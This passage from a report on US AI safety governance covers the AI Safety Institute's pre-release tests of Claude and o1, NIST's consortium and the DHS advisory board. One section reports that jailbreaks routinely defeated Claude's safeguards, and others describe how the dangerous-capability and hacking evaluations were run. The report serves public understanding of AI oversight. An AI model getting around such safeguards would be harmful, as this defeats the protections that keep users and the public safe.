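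The House members' objection is more serious, and it would have applied to anyone in the job. A chemist who measures lead in drinking water can check the instrument against a sample with a known amount of lead, but AI testers had no comparable reference for danger. They had to decide which tasks counted as signs of danger and how well a model had to do on them to cause concern, and personal beliefs can easily influence such decisions. In its summary of the May 2024 strategy, Commerce acknowledged that frontier AI lacked standardized metrics and that testing methods were underdeveloped. The institute and its critics therefore agreed about the state of the science but disagreed about whether to start testing anyway, a question Biden's deadlines had largely settled.

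Christiano's connection to Anthropic, a more ordinary conflict of interest, got less attention than his philosophy. In 2023 he and Matheny became two of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and able to elect a growing share of the company's directors, reaching a majority within four years. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the institute, according to a company notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

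He resigned at the right time, and the trust was designed to keep him from profiting if Anthropic did well. Still, less than five months after his appointment, the institute had agreements to test models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, his former employer. Commerce's announcement mentioned his time at OpenAI, but not the trust or whether he would recuse himself from tests of either company's models.

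## What the institute tested and published in 2024

The AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024, and by Christmas it had published results for a new model from each company. It had no legal power to demand models, so it could test only what the companies chose to share.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and would suggest safety improvements together with the UK AI Safety Institute.

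*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. Neither company therefore had a legal duty to hand over a particular model, give the testers a minimum time, fix what they found or delay a launch. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some companies that build frontier models.

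Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the two companies signed their agreements during a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. That push probably gave them another reason to show that voluntary testing could work. The institute's successor later renegotiated both agreements and by May 2026 had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

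### One evaluation, step by step

The first model tested was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their joint technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how they tested it during a limited period before release. They ran separate tests on cyberattacks, biology, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The institutes included software development because they reasoned that a model that is bad at hacking might still help someone build a model that is good at it.

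The testers first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and read the results closely for faults that made it seem weaker than it was, since a faulty tool can easily hide an ability that a patient user would find later. They then adjusted their instructions and software, ran the full tests, and corrected a few remaining bugs.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions toward a goal. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record, and repeated the process until the model finished or reached its message limit.

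For hacking, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The US institute took 40 from professional-level competitions. It gave the model ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. The rule makes a big difference to the scores, because

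chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^10

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. A model that succeeds only 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving the challenge at least once. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5 percent of the challenges by this measure, but succeeded in only 26.5 percent of its individual attempts.

The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, partly to make the answers less likely to be in a model's training data. Experts graded the challenges by difficulty. "Technical non-expert" tasks suited someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, while "apprentice" tasks suited a security professional with one to three years' experience. The top level of the scale was for well-resourced nation states, but none of the tasks were that difficult.

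For software, the US institute asked the model to improve nine machine-learning programs. It scored each attempt as

(model's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

If the starting program classified 50 percent of images correctly and the best human entry classified 90 percent correctly, a model that reached 70 percent would score 50 percent.

To see what the new model added, the institutes also ran most of the tests on models already available: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, the preview version of o1. They tuned their agents mainly for Anthropic's models to avoid underestimating the new one, which made small differences between companies' models less reliable.

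The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on October 22, and published them on November 19. They followed much the same procedure for OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5, and published those results on December 18.

### The scores

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
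| UK: non-expert hacking challenges | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: apprentice hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: nine machine-learning tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

(In one summary line of the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 46 percent for o1 on the apprentice challenges. Their detailed results give 36 percent, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.)

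Most of these gaps are small. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5 percent), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). The standard error, a measure of how much a score might vary with a different sample of challenges, was about 7.5 percentage points. The UK institute had only 13 or 14 apprentice challenges, so each success added about seven points.

The better evidence of progress is that o1 solved every US challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that no other model solved. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts. But in both rounds, no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. The hardest of these had taken almost 25 hours.

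When UK testers gave Claude hints on three challenges that it had failed alone, it still couldn't finish them.

Changing the test method could affect scores as much as changing the model. The upgraded Claude averaged 57 percent on the nine machine-learning tasks in November. A month later the US institute ran it on the same tasks for comparison with o1, and none of the comparison models, including Claude, scored above 49 percent. The testers had raised the limits from five attempts of 60 messages to ten attempts of 100 messages or two hours of tool use, and the November test had used a pre-release version of Claude. Claude's score was at least eight points lower than in November, a drop almost as large as its lead had been.

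For biology, the US institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills that includes scores from PhD-level biologists. The upgraded Claude did significantly worse than the experts on three of the five groups of questions. It roughly matched them at reading tables and, using standard software, did slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. In the main comparison, o1 did worse than the experts on everything except tables. The testers also made 200 of the sequence questions open-ended, and o1 and most of the other models generally did worse on these, which suggests they had got some multiple-choice questions right by eliminating wrong answers.

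None of the US questions directly tested knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, the US institute wrote that it did not yet know how the model's abilities might lead to real risks, and suggested observing people as they attempt laboratory work with AI help. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

The two institutes warned against reading their results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They had worked for a limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They had more trouble with o1, because the early version OpenAI supplied often made mistakes in using tools and formatting its answers. That version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. The testers built workarounds for the mistakes, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

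### Safeguards and the decision to release

The institutes published tests of safeguards only for Claude. They used jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's tests. The UK institute also used private jailbreaks and found it could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that a company can have other protections against misuse that they did not test.

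*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that the results on safeguards and biology "raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The alarm about safeguards was justified, since the attacks that worked were already public. The biology results are less clearly alarming, because a model can interpret sequences well in a multiple-choice test and still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

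There is no public record of either company changing or delaying a release because of these findings, though either could have made a change privately. NIST reported that both companies received results before launch, but it did not mention any response. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges the joint testing. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentions the tests but leaves out the results.

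The institutes' comparisons gave the companies little reason to hold back, since the new models mostly performed like models already available. But a developer could release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, and end up with a dangerous one without any single comparison showing a large jump. To catch that, testers would also need a fixed standard of danger, which the institute did not yet have.

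### Who controlled the testing

Because access was voluntary, the companies decided whether to take part, which version to provide and how long before launch to provide it. The version of o1 that OpenAI provided had faults, and the testers had to spend some of their limited time getting around them. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned of similar problems in Trump's voluntary review of models with hacking abilities, which could have gaps if major developers declined to join or the review period was too short.

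However, the companies don't seem to have controlled what the institutes wrote. The US and UK testers chose the tests themselves and published the embarrassing finding about Anthropic's safeguards.

In 2024, the agreements were the institute's only way to see an unreleased model, which is the usual defense of them. Even Biden's reporting rule did not give officials the models themselves. If the institute had refused the companies' terms, it would have had to wait for the release and test what any customer could buy.

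This justifies signing the agreements, but it doesn't show that they were enough. The US institute's published scores came from public benchmarks, which it could have run on launch day. Early access mainly gave it a chance to warn a company, and perhaps the rest of the government, before the model's release. A warning was useful only if the company would act on it, and neither test found a problem serious enough to show what a company would do.

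### The national security memorandum and TRAINS

Two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude, Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary tests before and after release. Within 180 days, the institute had to pursue pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, take harmful actions on its own, or build other dangerous models.

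If the institute or another agency found that a model could significantly harm the public, the institute would pass the findings and any recommendations to the developer. The memorandum gave nobody the power to enforce the recommendations. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings, whether it thought any fixes were necessary, and how good the test methods were.

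In its memorandum, the White House divided the testing by expertise and secrecy. The institute would lead unclassified work, the National Security Agency would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Department of Energy would handle nuclear and radiological risks. The White House also told the institute to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate", but neither of the evaluations published in 2024 covered them.

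On November 20 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Participants from these departments included the National Security Agency and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The institute chaired the taskforce, which planned to develop tests and carry out joint risk assessments.

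For the o1 evaluation, the institute got the kind of help from other agencies that Elizabeth Kelly had planned to get. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

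Biden's memorandum outlasted his executive order by more than 16 months. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which focuses on getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly and assigns no task to Commerce or NIST. TRAINS continued, and NIST said in May 2026 that the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Guidance on misuse

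The institute's main advice to developers was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the 2023 order. The guidance was voluntary and covered only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

The second draft, US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers a model from planning to public use. It recommends that developers identify how people might misuse the model, plan how to manage the risk, and protect the model from theft. Before release, they should measure and reduce the risk. Afterward, they should watch for misuse, respond to it, and disclose how they manage these risks.

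Measuring the risk is the difficult part. The institute explained that inexpensive early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm, but that a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. Developers may also lack the secret or specialized knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help with a weapon.

SIIA, a software industry association, had raised a similar problem with the first draft. SIIA wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet give technical guidance. In the second draft, the institute acknowledged that some objectives might be impossible to achieve fully with existing science, which partly addresses the complaint. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a system for reporting incidents after release. The second draft encourages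 the public to report misuse to existing databases, among other places.

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. In response, the institute added long appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological risks, and adapted its advice for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

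The institute also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. This is why it compared Claude and o1 with older models. This approach avoids blaming a developer for information that anyone can find in a library, but its results depend heavily on what the tester treats as already available.

### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

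The day after TRAINS began, the United States hosted the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists its founding members as institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports more than $11 million in promised research funding, including $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development.

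The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tried a joint test that autumn. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, one of them covering 14 languages. The model's weights were public, so the institutes didn't need Meta's permission. NIST explained that the purpose was to learn how to run tests together. It said models probably already scored too high on two of the benchmarks for the results to be very informative.

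In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) points out the loss of "safety", a word the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the change followed a meeting in San Diego and that Britain became the network's coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul, where members continued work on shared testing practices. NIST has announced the network's list of key practices and open questions alongside the American center's own work.

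## The consortium of outside organizations

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the institute in 2024. Other organizations could apply to take part in its work through the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which NIST set up for joint research on measuring and testing AI. The consortium's members included RAND and several smaller groups that study catastrophic risks.

### How an organization joined

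NIST called for members on November 2, 2023, the day after Harris announced the institute. Applicants had to send a letter of interest describing their intended role, their expertise, and the products, data or services they would contribute. The call, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists 17 kinds of useful expertise, including AI safety, red-teaming, fairness and economics. Members could also offer AI models or space for workshops.

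NIST planned to choose from the complete letters first come, first served, so in principle it did not rank applicants by merit or by their views on AI. NIST received more than 600 letters before applications closed on January 15, 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. By the end of the year, the consortium had roughly half that many members.

Each new member signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment and data for joint research, and settle who will own any inventions. The laboratory cannot pay the partner under a CRADA, although the partner can pay the laboratory. If the law barred an organization from signing a CRADA, NIST could admit it under a different kind of agreement.

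NIST did not mention a membership fee in its call. For most members the main burden was probably staff time, which a bank can spare more easily than a nonprofit with ten employees.

### Who the members were

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on February 8, 2024, with more than 200 members. NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams so far, though the members also included a seed company and the New York Public Library. The founding list that NIST (2024) published has 224 different names, which fall roughly into these groups:

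| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including consultancies and law firms | 117 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, JPMorgan Chase, Deere |
| Universities and their institutes | 37 | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Ohio State |
| Safety research groups | 8 | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR AI, SaferAI, SecureBio, Center for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI |
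| Trade associations | 12 | Bank Policy Institute, Frontier Model Forum |
| Government bodies | 3 | Technology offices of California and Kansas |
| Civil society groups, think tanks and other nonprofits | 47 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Electronic Privacy Information Center, National Fair Housing Alliance, RAND |

Some of these choices are debatable. RAND and CSET employ catastrophic-risk experts but study many other subjects, and Gladstone AI is a company that works on extreme risks. Counting all three as safety research groups would raise that category's share of the members from just under 4 percent to about 5 percent. The list also has seven banks, almost as many as the eight safety research groups.

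Membership passed 280 by June 2024 and 290 by December.

### The working groups and their results

NIST organized the work into five groups: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (material that AI has made or altered), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) said these groups would "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of Biden's order. The original call had listed nine broad jobs, such as developing benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, providing test environments, and writing guidance on the skills AI workers need.

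The most specific public account of the members' work comes from their first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland in December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three presentations. One was about a voluntary template for reporting how an organization manages the risks of generative AI. Another was about testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, which involves measuring the model's abilities and working out how an attacker might use them. The third was an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service. NIST summarized each presentation in a sentence, without detailed findings.

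FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* complained in 2026 that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing, because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That criticism is slightly too harsh, since the 2023 call gave the goals and NIST announced the December meeting. But NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and an outsider can't judge a test for biological risk from a one-sentence summary.

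NIST's published guidance is also hard to credit to the consortium, even on subjects that its groups covered. For a report on synthetic content, NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* credits a separate body, the Generative AI Public Working Group, and says NIST would also draw on responses to a public request for information. The institute revised its guidance on misuse after public comments, including one from a consortium member, the software association SIIA. SIIA may have made the same points earlier inside a working group, but only its comment is public.

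Members had little formal power. NIST warned in its call that it could not guarantee it would use their submissions, and it gave them no vote on its guidance. They could not set policy, and if they persuaded NIST's scientists, they could expect at most a change in a voluntary document.

Joining also did not give members the right to examine the unreleased models that OpenAI and Anthropic shared with the institute. A developer could bring a model to a consortium project, but the 2023 call did not require developers to do so.

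### The changed agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, NIST sent members a revised agreement. WIRED reported that the new version dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and added reducing ideological bias as a priority. In April, Whitford wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (2025) that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners, though political tension was not new at NIST.

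NIST was slower to change its public descriptions of the consortium. In mid-March 2025 its website still described an effort to create "safe and trustworthy" AI. The wording changed over the next year and a half:

| Document | What the consortium was meant to promote or enable |
|---|---|
| Call for members, November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| Answers to common questions, June 2025 | "effective and reliable AI systems" |
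| Relaunch notice, May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| Call for members, October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence" |

The June 2025 version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) uses the new phrase "effective and reliable" but still refers to a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI" in the paragraph above.

The change in the skills NIST asked for is clearer. Seven of the 17 areas in the 2023 call are missing from the list on NIST's website in October 2026: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, cooperation between people and AI, and methods that study technology together with its social setting. NIST added one area, security vulnerabilities. The seven include the three terms that WIRED reported missing from the March 2025 agreement. The omission of red-teaming is surprising because one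 of the five original working groups was devoted to it.

Adding ideological bias can be defended on scientific grounds, because researchers can measure a chatbot's political slant, for example by asking it to defend opposite sides of a question and comparing the answers. Dropping fairness at the same time is harder to justify, because a lending program that treats equally reliable borrowers differently is also biased. NIST does not mention ideological bias in its October 2026 call or in its descriptions of the current task groups, so the wording that drew the most attention in 2025 has had little visible effect on the consortium's research plans.

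The edits hurt both fairness researchers and researchers on AI takeover, the two sides of the older argument over AI priorities. The 2023 list covered both fields, but the 2026 list names neither. Members can still study these subjects, but they have less reason to think that NIST wants the results.

### The relaunch in 2026

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) cited a 2020 law on AI research, an executive order that Trump signed in January 2025, and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It no longer relied on Biden's order. FedScoop traced the new name and scope to a recommendation in the Action Plan.

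NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work, but would also support investment in science that uses AI and promote American AI technology. It set up six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Zero drafts on testing | Prepare early drafts of testing standards for private standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Build tools for ARIA, a NIST program that assesses AI's risks and impacts |
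| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify the most important gaps in the science of testing |
| Bias effects and generative AI limitations | Work with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models |
| Documentation cards | Write templates for describing data, models and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share methods for measuring AI's relevance to these risks |

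The group on chemical and biological security matters most to catastrophic-risk experts. It is the only one of the six that NIST described as a restart of an earlier group. None of the six is specifically about loss of human control or models that carry out cyberattacks. The group working with IARPA studies attacks, but its purpose is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

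Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, NIST now screens applicants, including foreign organizations, and every person who contributes must be named in their organization's agreement. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" that August, which suggests that little had been happening before then.

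The amended agreement also limits what members can say publicly about the consortium. They can share NIST's announcements and use one approved statement, which says they are collaborating with NIST on measurement and that NIST does not endorse their products. A member that wants to publish an opinion article should send NIST the draft to "review and clear". NIST presumably means articles about the consortium, though its answer doesn't say so.

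There is a reasonable case for the approved statement, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a seal of approval. Rob Reich had the same worry about the institute's tests. Clearing opinion articles is more troubling, because many of the nonprofit members exist partly to criticize government policy. A company that wants a contract or a good relationship with Commerce has less to lose by keeping quiet than these nonprofits do.

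NIST may also run separate groups for national security research and choose their participants at its "sole discretion", according to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). These groups would have extra security requirements, so ordinary members may not be able to take part in the most sensitive work.

### How much influence membership gave

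Fewer than one in 20 of the consortium's founding members were safety research groups, but two of the three presentations in December 2024 were about misuse, one of them specifically about chemistry and biology. This is some evidence that catastrophic-risk experts influenced its choice of subjects. However, Biden's order had already listed chemical and biological weapons as a priority, and NIST had announced working groups on capability evaluations and red-teaming when the consortium began. The safety groups probably helped with work that the government had already decided to do.

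People who worked directly with NIST were better placed. METR had grown out of Paul Christiano's testing project, so it would have had a contact at the institute even without the consortium. People with other priorities could also work directly with NIST. NIST's June 2024 slides list Rumman Chowdhury, who had criticized the ideology of AI safety research, as an associate on one of its teams.

Companies made up just over half of the founding members, or nearly 60 percent counting their trade associations. Many were small consultancies or start-ups, so the figure overstates the share of large firms. It mattered more that large firms could assign specialists to several groups at once. They also had the models and much of the data needed for useful research.

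The biggest AI developers needed the consortium least, because OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the institute directly and several technology chief executives sat on the Homeland Security board. For a small nonprofit, a working group might have been the only regular contact with NIST's scientists. The consortium therefore widened access more than a count of its corporate members suggests, even if that access did not lead to much.

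NIST's membership list, as updated on October 20, 2026, has about 190 entries, roughly a third fewer than at the end of 2024. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Data & Society and UnidosUS are no longer on it. Neither are Bank of America, Hugging Face, Pfizer, Princeton and Stanford, so the departures were not limited to groups that might have objected to the new wording. NIST does not explain the departures. Some organizations may have refused the amendment, while others may have lost interest or not finished the paperwork.

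The 2026 list includes companies that were not founding members, such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Elon Musk's xAI. All but one of the eight original safety research groups, SecureBio, are still on it. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, is now a member.

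## The Homeland Security advisory board on AI

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a much smaller and more prominent group than NIST's consortium of hundreds of organizations. Its 22 founding members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet. The board advised the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and water systems. It lasted less than eleven months and helped produce one main document.

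### Legal basis and remit

In Section 4.3 of the 2023 order, the White House told the secretary of homeland security to create the board under the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The board was to include AI experts from companies, universities and government, and to advise on security, resilience and incident response wherever infrastructure used AI. That infrastructure spanned 16 sectors, from defense and energy to food and agriculture, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*.

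Other tasks in Section 4.3 had more force. Agencies had 90 days to assess how AI might make infrastructure in their sectors easier to attack or more likely to fail. DHS had 180 days to work NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators. Once the guidelines were ready, White House officials had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making suitable parts of them mandatory, and Biden gave the board no formal role in that decision.

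DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) describes the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature". The board could have up to 35 members besides the secretary, who chaired it but had no vote. Members served two-year terms, and the secretary could dismiss them at any time.

Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". The act normally requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open most of them to the public and release their papers. Secrecy is easier to defend for discussions of how someone might cut off a city's power than for discussions of biased software, which the board also took up.

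All the members were "representative members", who spoke for their companies or other groups. Such members are exempt from the federal conflict-of-interest laws that apply to a professor on loan to the White House. An executive with a large stake in an AI company could therefore advise on AI without selling the shares or sitting out a discussion.

### The founding members

DHS announced the board's members on April 26, 2024. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduces the announcement.

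| Type of member | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software, network and chip companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
| Infrastructure operators and defense industry | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
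| Public officials | 3 | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House science adviser) |
| Civil rights and civil liberties leaders | 3 | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Academics and other researchers | 3 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings) |

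Amodei seems to have been the only member with a research background in catastrophic risk. He had worked with Paul Christiano at OpenAI on the 2017 experiments with human feedback, and his company tested its models for dangerous abilities. Altman, who was not a safety researcher, had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as had Amodei. Prabhakar dealt with these risks as Biden's adviser. Chowdhury had publicly criticized the ideology of AI safety research, and the civil rights leaders were mostly concerned with discrimination.

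Neither RAND nor any of the eight safety research groups in NIST's consortium had a seat on the board. If anyone at a meeting raised the possibility of losing control of an AI system, it was probably someone from a company that was building AI systems.

The members' statements in the announcement show how differently they understood the job. Amodei wrote about testing frontier systems, Bastian about predicting turbulence and scheduling crews, and Wiley about bias and hate speech.

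### The first meeting

The board first met on May 6, 2024. Mayorkas described the discussion the next day at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event in San Francisco. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, members discussed infrastructure security, and several warned that the department's own use of AI could perpetuate "implicit bias". Mayorkas also said that the board had started on plans to guard against malicious uses and unintended effects of AI.

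GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* quotes Mayorkas saying that civil rights and civil liberties were "part and parcel of safety". He thought the board could help countries make their AI rules more consistent because it included people who ran international companies.

This was a broader idea of safety than the AI Safety Institute's. Executives held most of the seats on the DHS board, but Mayorkas's account suggests that the civil rights members were heard. He planned quarterly meetings. Because of the exemption, the department did not have to publish minutes, so it's hard to know how the members' views changed or who won any arguments.

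### What the November 2024 framework asked for

On November 14, nine days after Trump won the election, DHS published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which it had written in consultation with the board. Mayorkas told reporters that it was "exceedingly rare" for leading AI developers to work directly with civil society on such questions, according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024).

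The framework followed earlier work by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS. According to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, the agency had identified three kinds of danger: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. For example, a hacker might use a model to find a flaw in a water company's software, or feed false readings to an AI system that manages the company's pumps. The system might also get the pressure wrong without any interference from a hacker.

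DHS divided responsibility for preventing such failures among five groups and organized its advice under five tasks: securing the computing environment, designing models responsibly, governing data, deploying systems safely, and monitoring how they perform. The main requests below include those Boak (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*.

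| Group | What DHS asked it to do |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers of hardware and software; protect data centers physically |
| AI developers | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities; align them with "human-centric values"; protect privacy; control access to models and data |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Secure existing computer systems; account for AI in cybersecurity plans; be open about how they use AI |
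| Civil society, including universities and consumer advocates | Help develop standards; research ways to evaluate AI used in infrastructure |
| Governments | Use laws and regulations to advance standards and protect rights; help the public in emergencies; use AI responsibly; not fund discriminatory technologies |

Under the framework, if an electric utility bought an AI system to predict demand, the cloud company would protect the machines running it, and the developer would test the model and control who could change it. The utility would secure the network connecting the model to its equipment, monitor the accuracy of the predictions, and tell people how it was using AI. After a blackout, this division of labor could at least make it clearer which party had neglected which task.

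The framework's request that developers test for dangerous capabilities came closest to the concerns of catastrophic-risk experts. It probably changed little for the largest companies because they had promised similar tests in July 2023, and NIST's institute had published a more detailed draft on misuse four months before the framework. The advice may have been more useful to a small developer selling to a utility, or to a utility that didn't know what to ask its supplier. Morrison Foerster (2025) described the framework as "targeted and practical guidance".

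### Guidance without enforcement

No company had to follow the framework. In its announcement, carried in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), DHS acknowledged that "no comprehensive regulation currently exists" for AI in infrastructure. Mayorkas called the document "descriptive and not prescriptive" and said AI was changing too quickly for detailed instructions. He expected board members to apply it in their own organizations and persuade others to do the same.

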